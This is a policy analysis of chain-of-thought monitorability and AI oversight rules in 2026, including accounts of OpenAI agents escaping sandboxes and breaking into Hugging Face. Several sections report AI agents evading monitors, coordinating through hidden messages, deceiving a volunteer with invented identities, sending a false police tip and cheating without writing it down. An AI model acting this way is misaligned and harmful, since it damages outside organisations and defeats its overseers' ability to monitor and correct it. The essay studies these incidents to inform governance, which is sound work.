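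Ordinary customer access is a poor substitute, as AISI found when up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from its long tests of Astra. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a more thorough arrangement, the embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its safety claims. These include claims that its monitors cover all internal use, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators could read raw reasoning without taking copies away, but the arrangement depends on the company's consent.

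A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile voluntary access can be. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. All three dispute the company's account. OpenAI maintains that they mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part in the dismissals.

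Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But when access is informal, an employee has to guess how much an evaluator is allowed to know, and may lose their job for guessing wrong. A written right of access would protect both the employee and the company, which would be less exposed to disclosures it never agreed to.

### Reporting that a model has become harder to monitor

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU Code, the reporting the researchers requested takes the form of a filing with the AI Office. A signatory must submit a Safety and Security Model Report when it places a model with systemic risk on the European market. In it, the company describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation.

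The report must also cover developments that could affect how other companies manage risk. One of the Code's examples is a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. The same part of the report covers new architectures that materially improve on the state of the art, so the AI Office may know more about Astra's design than the public does.

With Astra, the larger problem is what the text leaves out, so a company in OpenAI's position could claim that its text was nearly as legible as before. That defence would be weak, because the Code gives legibility only as an example of information about how well safeguards work, and a monitor that catches less is clearly a less effective safeguard.

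Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that conceals a decline loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the AI Act. If it has also breached the Act, the Commission can fine it and restrict or withdraw the model. The public would have trouble noticing a breach, because signatories publish at most a summary of the Model Report.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, not trends. They must tell the state if a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Astra results would not qualify because they came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors. Cases where agents tamper with monitoring during real work come much closer to meeting these conditions.

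Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, along with their methods and limitations. OpenAI had begun to do something similar before Astra. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, was the first model with a controllability score in its system card. It controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. This kind of baseline made the later jump visible, because a company that starts measuring only after a decline has no earlier result for comparison.

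In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests and the code for computing the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Other developers could now report comparable figures, although public test questions may end up in training data. A common test is necessary because OpenAI's and AISI's controllability scores for Astra are far apart, and a duty to "report controllability" would let a company choose the more flattering test.

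Without such a duty, a decline in readability may go unnoticed. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved. The institute advises developers to measure their exposure, preserve the oversight channels they have and invest in new techniques as a fallback, but it cannot compel them to do so. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026 and summarised by Inc. Russia, the institute's leaders announced that draft industry standards would follow within weeks. The standards will be voluntary and will cover monitoring, the transparency of automated research and risk management.

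### Avoiding training and designs that cause the loss

OpenAI's best-known practice for keeping reasoning readable is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that decide a model's reward, so that the model does not learn to leave out suspicious steps. When it announced o1, OpenAI gave the same reason for not training the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users.

OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some reinforcement learning, against its own rule. It investigated and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused him. The remaining 20% is a reason to have outside reviews,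 and so is the fact that only the developer has the data to show that its mistake did no harm.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh monitorability with everything else when they train or release a model, but they do not ask for a ban on methods that reduce it. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might return to an earlier saved version. A developer that adopts an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might explain the decision in the system card. A developer might also accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, greatly improves the model's behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum allows for the same trade-off, and both leave the weighing to the developer.

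The developers' frameworks treat readable reasoning mainly as a safeguard that a model may or may not need:

- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of February 2025, proposes automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning once the model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control. For models that could do so even under such monitoring, it offers further research.
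- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability, for example in cybersecurity. A drop in monitorability does not move a model to a higher level, though it can weaken the case that the safeguards at that level are sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and judges at each stage whether its protections are enough in combination.
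- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since its third version of February 2026, relies on risk reports that the company writes about its own models. A loss of monitorability would belong in such a report wherever Anthropic's argument for safety depends on reading the chain of thought.

These are promises, but SB 53 gives some of them legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As a side effect, a company that writes a precise rule about chains of thought into its framework takes on a legal risk that a company with a vague framework avoids.

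OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that a strict ban on reducing monitorability would be very hard to write. It examines two indirect measures, controllability and the ability to solve problems without written steps. Models that are better at predicting text after pre-training can do more without written steps. Some architecture changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. A rule against everything that reduces monitorability would therefore forbid better pre-training, and with it most progress. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

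The evidence about particular methods also changes quickly. The study that The Decoder described in March found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, but in Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. A regulator who listed safe and unsafe methods in the spring would have had to reverse part of the list by the autumn.

A narrower duty could cover deliberate choices. A developer would have to record its reasons whenever it rewards or penalises the content of the chain of thought, and measure how a new architecture affects monitorability before building a flagship model on it. An auditor could check both from the company's records, and neither requirement would prevent the developer from training a better model.

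### The release of Astra

OpenAI disclosed the decline on 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among seven points that readers most need to know about the launch, and acknowledges that models like Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. *Astra is hard to monitor* says OpenAI plays down how much it has lost, but calls its statements on the subject otherwise excellent.

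The critics wanted the loss of readable reasoning to count against the release itself. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, written the day before, described OpenAI as about to cross a safety red line. He pointed out that OpenAI had itself admitted that better monitoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and was now adopting a technique that could make monitoring harder or impossible. Mint's *Caution* objects that if less visible reasoning makes a model cheaper and stronger, the first company to accept that trade-off pushes its rivals to do the same.

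The three dismissed researchers put the demand most precisely in a joint letter in October. They wrote that companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on monitorability for safety. Korbak and Balesni also led the 2025 paper, which only asked developers to weigh monitorability and warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought might rule out better safety methods. The letter's condition partly reconciles the two positions, because a developer that no longer needs the chain of thought for safety, having replaced it with another method, would be free to give it up.

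OpenAI replies that the main protection is alignment, meaning that the model does not try to misbehave, and that Astra was better aligned than Sol in its tests. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitors. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which it says requires significant compute.

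Wider monitoring can make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose monitors previously covered half of all external use and caught 90% of the misbehaviour in that half, or 45% of the total. If they now cover everything but catch only 60%, the total rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's decision could have left customers better protected in this way. Where monitors already covered everything, the same drop in detection simply reduces the total caught. OpenAI describes the external system as a parallel to its internal one, so its internal use of Astra probably gained much less from the extension.

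The appeal to alignment is harder to accept because part of the evidence for alignment comes from the chain of thought, which has become less complete. This gives OpenAI less reason to be confident about alignment when it wants to rely on it more.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a co-author of the paper, responded to the concern about architecture too. According to Understanding AI, he wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much OpenAI can have changed, but GPT-4 is an odd comparison when the complaint is about the difference between Astra and Sol. Depth also matters less to overseers than how much reasoning Astra can do without writing it down.

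The Code did not forbid OpenAI from releasing Astra in Europe. But as a signatory, OpenAI had to tell the AI Office about the loss of readability when it placed the model on the European market, and explain why the remaining risks were still acceptable. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including loss of control. If OpenAI's case on that risk relied on monitors that read the chain of thought, it had to account for their weaker performance, though only OpenAI and the AI Office know how it did so.

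OpenAI followed the 2025 recommendations well on testing and publication. It is much less clear whether the company gave the results real weight, because the safety overview names no level of monitorability at which OpenAI would have held Astra back. OpenAI did later hold back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. But the next model is better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI still released that model, so disclosing the decline in monitorability has not yet slowed it.

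### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. They start from the incidents of 2026, which included the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems. Anthropic's agents also ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a third party's test environment and hacked several companies.

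A log of actions proves that the agent sent the police tip, but not whether it mistook the police website for part of a simulation, misread its evidence, or set out to mislead. Each explanation calls for a different fix and bears differently on whether Anthropic was careless. If the plan was in the chain of thought and nobody looked, the company failed to use a warning it had, but if the model wrote nothing there, the company can reply that it had no way of knowing.

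Developers could have an incentive to build models that write out less of their reasoning, since these leave less evidence against the company. Courts could remove this incentive by treating the decision to deploy such a model as a possible fault in itself. The case for readable reasoning is weaker under strict liability, where a victim needs to prove only that the company's agent caused the damage, and network logs may be enough for that. Readable reasoning matters most for deciding blame and preventing similar damage, and less for compensation.

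Courts can use a chain of thought as evidence even though it may be unfaithful, because they already handle incomplete and self-serving records, such as company emails, by comparing them with other evidence. Agents that cheated in AISI's tests often wrote nothing about it, so a court that trusted the text alone would sometimes acquit the wrong party. An explicit plan to deceive is strong evidence when the agent's later actions confirm it, but silence is only weak evidence of innocence. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about safety when they warn that harmless-looking text can create a false sense of security.

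A stronger objection is that a mandate might reward text that merely looks good. Suppose a law set a minimum score for legibility and coverage, the two measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. These scores are easy to compute, so a developer could easily train on them. The model would learn to write clear and complete-looking explanations whether or not they described its reasoning. The use of chains of thought as evidence in court adds to the pressure, because each damaging one gives other developers a reason to make theirs less incriminating.

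Even a company that does not intend to cheat may select for models that misbehave without writing about it, if it repeatedly uses the reasoning text to find misbehaviour and then changes the training until the monitor stops flagging any. A legal duty should therefore not set a standard for how the text looks. It is safer to prohibit unrecorded training on the text, and to have outsiders plant misbehaviour and measure how often a monitor catches it, using tests the developer has not seen.

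Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping chains of thought secret. They are such good material for distillation that a leaked audit file could be very valuable to a competitor. thezvi notes that OpenAI strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2. The risk of distillation is a good reason not to publish chains of thought. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from auditors who read them on the company's premises, and almost no reason to avoid reporting a decline in readability, since a competitor can't use a table of scores for distillation.

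Other kinds of monitoring might make readable reasoning unnecessary. OpenAI now combines several, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, this system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September it caught a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

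The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI built the expanded system after the Hugging Face attack and knew what the replay contained. Neither case shows that the reasoning text is dispensable, since the reviewer models read it in both. Experts interviewed by AISI disagree about whether watching actions and blocking dangerous ones will be enough to prevent harm. According to Understanding AI, studying a model's internal computations has so far produced few practical tools for supervision. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text, but someone would then have to show that the translation is faithful.

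A developer that claims to have a substitute for readable chains of thought can test the claim by running its monitors on the same planted attacks twice, once with the chain of thought and once without it. If the monitors catch as many attacks without the text, the developer does not need it to stop attacks. Investigators may still need it, because a probe that signals deception does not explain what the agent was trying to achieve.

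## Risk during training and internal use

Most duties on developers take effect when they release a model. A reasoning model can be at its most capable before then, because its developer can run it with far more inference-time compute than customers would pay for. The developer can also use the results to train a successor. The model can also do harm before release, since training it on long tasks means letting an unfinished model use tools for hours.

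### Training a model on its own best answers

Ord's case against compute thresholds concerned inference after release. In the other half of his essay, he considers a developer that uses heavy inference during training. In the simplest version, a reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, software picks out those that work, and the developer adds them to the pre-training data of the next model. Ord thinks this alone would matter little for governance, because it would only let developers keep scaling up pre-training. He is more concerned about a repeating cycle called iterated distillation and amplification.

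OpenAI's o1 can illustrate one round. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised its accuracy from 74% to 83%. Suppose a developer has the model vote this way on a large collection of mathematics problems. This amplification step produces better answers but uses 64 times the compute. In the distillation step, the developer trains a successor on each problem and one attempt that reached the winning answer, so that the successor learns to reach it in a single attempt. If the successor averages, say, 80% with one attempt, it has kept two thirds of the gain while using roughly the original amount of compute. The next round begins with a vote among 64 of the successor's attempts, which may score higher than 83%.

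The same example shows how the gains could stop. A vote corrects mistakes that a model makes only some of the time, but where the most common answer is wrong, the successor learns the mistake more firmly. A program that checks the answers can prevent this in mathematics and programming. No such program exists for a legal opinion or a business plan, so the cycle may work in some fields and fail in others. Ord adds that the cycle might level off quickly, need a larger model in every round, take too long, or require years of engineering.

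His precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that began by playing Go at random. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, calling its neural network thousands of times to search possible moves. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and about 1,160 rounds. Its rating with search was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version and a little over 3,000 for the best human players.

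Without search, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 3,055. Distillation had taken its network from random play to a professional level, but playing far beyond human level still required heavy inference. If language models behave the same way, a developer that sells the cheap successor will still have a stronger version in house whenever it is willing to pay for the extra inference.

Go is an unusually favourable case, since every game has a clear winner. In October 2025 Ord wrote that no AI company had yet been seen to use the cycle successfully for language models, which he took as a reason for caution about its usefulness. There are partial examples, but they amount to a round or two, far fewer than AlphaGo Zero went through. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, and DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1 before it built the final R1 on V3. xAI reportedly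 used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. Ord saw no significant improvement in performance, though he calls this evidence inconclusive.

### Why the best model may stay inside the company

A developer in the middle of such a cycle has little reason to release each model. The next round will soon make the model obsolete and needs the chips that would otherwise serve customers, and rivals could distil the model from its public outputs. Ord warns in his original essay that a company could make its leading models much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. Officials and the public could not try these models, so they would be less prepared when one was released. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them. In the later version of his essay, he adds that the problem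 may be a reason to prefer rules for whole companies over rules for individual models.

The secrecy would not always be complete. Inference that produces private training data counts towards the European compute threshold, and a developer may have to notify the European Commission before training begins. But these rules help little with a model that the developer never intends to put on the market.

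OpenAI had such a model in July 2026. It attributes the attack on Hugging Face primarily to an internal-only research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI did not intend to release the model, so a safety test tied to release would not have covered it. OpenAI has not said that it made the model through repeated distillation, so the case supports Ord's point about hidden models but not his forecast of how developers will build them.

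### The incidents of July and September

OpenAI published its technical report on the attack in August. The company had been running cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most its models could do. On 8 July, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day it began to contain the agents and notified Hugging Face, which had already announced the break-in.

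METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them rather than stealing the answers.

The attack followed two months of warning signs. On 8 May, a training run accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, which required files from the internet when the agent had no internet access. The agent searched for a solution for a long time and tried but failed to break through the restriction. By the end of the month, agents were leaving messages for one another and some had reached the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an evaluation whose agents were exploring OpenAI's internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared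 internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a day before agents found another way out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The September incident was much smaller. A research model in a training run used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, whereas in July the company took 11 days to notice that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and the main reported effect was a pause in training.

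The consequences of the July attack are still growing. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data, but after a wider review of its agents' activity, the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

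### Reasoning or poor containment?

The agents reached Hugging Face because containment was poor. Agents in many separate runs used a shared login to pass messages through an internal service, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations after fixing only some of the weaknesses. If the containment had worked and OpenAI had responded faster in June, the same agents would probably have harmed nobody outside the company.

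A failed barrier does not explain why the models attempted these attacks. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, of the incidents known by early August, only the Hugging Face attack involved a break-out. In other cases, an outside evaluator mistakenly gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access, and the models then broke into real organisations. AISI deliberately gave its agents access. One of them invented several identities to persuade a volunteer on an open-source project to accept malicious code. During AISI's tests, an agent also continued its malicious activity after recognising that it was on the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These tests had no barrier that could fail, and the models had been through alignment training.

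Reasoning probably contributed by making the model more persistent. A model that answers immediately would have failed the impossible task in May and stopped. OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence lets long-running models solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured, and restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

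Reinforcement learning may have contributed even more. OpenAI trained its internal research model during the weeks when agents could, by accident, exchange messages and reach the internet. If agents that used these routes earned higher rewards, training would have made later agents more likely to look for similar ones. Shortening the model's chain of thought afterwards would not remove this tendency, because it would be in the model's parameters. Model size is a less likely explanation, because the research model drove most of the attack and was about as large as Sol.

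The number of agents mattered too. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

In July, a single successful attempt mattered even more than this suggests, because the agents shared what they found. A sandbox that stops 99.9% of attempts is therefore not good enough for a large evaluation.

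The existing evidence does not establish how much reasoning contributed to the July attack. To measure this, researchers would have to run the same model with different amounts of reasoning in a safe simulation of the same flawed environment. The evidence does suggest that reasoning and the training behind it made the agents more likely to attempt a break-out and better at it, while containment determined whether outsiders were harmed. The attack also shows a conflict in safety testing, because evaluators learn most about a model's abilities from long runs with large budgets and few safeguards, and the attack began under those conditions.

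### The pauses in training

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons, the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

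OpenAI used the pause to isolate untrusted code better, tighten network restrictions and extend its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers, and says the stricter security caused significant costs and delays. A competitor that skipped these measures would save that money and time, at least until it had its own incident.

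Anthropic also paused some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after its second pause, in September, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It made this public on 23 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It says the exercise revealed no way out that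 agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

Outside evidence is less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

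### Safety cases before training continues

During the September pause, OpenAI also published guidelines for deciding whether a run should go ahead, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September). They argue that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

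To make a safety case for a training run, a developer has to argue in advance that it can contain a model that does not yet exist, because the run is meant to give the model new abilities. OpenAI partly addresses this by having versions of the model saved during training attack the sandbox and surrounding infrastructure, then repairing whatever they break. This tests the defences against the model only as it was at the last save, so the faster the model is improving, the sooner the result goes out of date.

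The argument has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, check whether the model recognises tests, and block the run if this recognition reaches a set limit. They should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. This rule would have made little difference on 27 June, because staff did respond and judged that the run could continue.

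The review procedure addresses that kind of misjudgment more directly. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of it. Another member of staff looks for gaps in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. A finding that could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, must trigger a plan for pausing all affected runs.

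Individual vetoes are better than a majority decision because one worried reviewer can stop a run. But the reviewers all work for a company that loses money and time when they use their veto. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to a finished model that employees use for their own work. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

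By 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. This goes further than its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, but requires them during development, regardless of release plans, only at the "Critical" level. OpenAI first raised the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity on 7 August, nearly four weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a rule that applies only at the highest capability level can evidently take effect too late.

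### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. OpenAI applies both SB 53 and the AI Act in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which extends the company's risk process to internal deployment "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

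The law counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that. It is also unclear whether a model in training, or an agent taking a test, counts as being in internal use. If neither does, the law does not cover the situations in which both of OpenAI's incidents occurred.

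European law is less clear about internal use. Ord concludes that oversight applies only once a model is on the European market, which fits the AI Act's exclusion of models still in research or development. But Ansari, citing an analysis by Pistillo, says the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, gives this view some support. It exempts a company's own model when the model is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The exemption might also not cover a model that helps build a company's next product, since that model could well be essential to the product. However, a recital guides interpretation and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

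The obligations are clearer for a model that does reach the European market. Article 55 requires its developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. The Code of Practice also has signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, although the full Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. Ansari finds that nobody has yet worked out how the obligations would apply to internal use while a model is running. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a developer to get approval before starting or continuing a training run, nor does SB 53.

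### Who checks the safety cases

No public authority has to approve a safety case for training, and no outside body can veto one. OpenAI's guidelines make safety cases available to internal oversight bodies, such as the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and call for giving auditors enough access to verify them.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it presents as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. OpenAI describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases". They will test many of the same claims as the safety cases,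 but the assessors do not decide whether a run continues.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo Research's terms in detail. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether any model has attempted it in internal use, and whether its reasoning would give it away. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they can explain how the removals affect their conclusions. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

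thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that these terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The objection is fair, and the restriction on employees' statements could matter a great deal. In July the documents alone would have shown that an evaluation continued after an alarm, but only the people on call could have explained why they thought that was safe.

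State attorneys general may have more power to compel answers. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general secured commitments about how it makes safety decisions of this kind. They could ask whether the company kept those commitments when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Like California's lawsuit, such an inquiry would examine a decision after the harm, but a check on safety cases would have to happen while the run can still be stopped.
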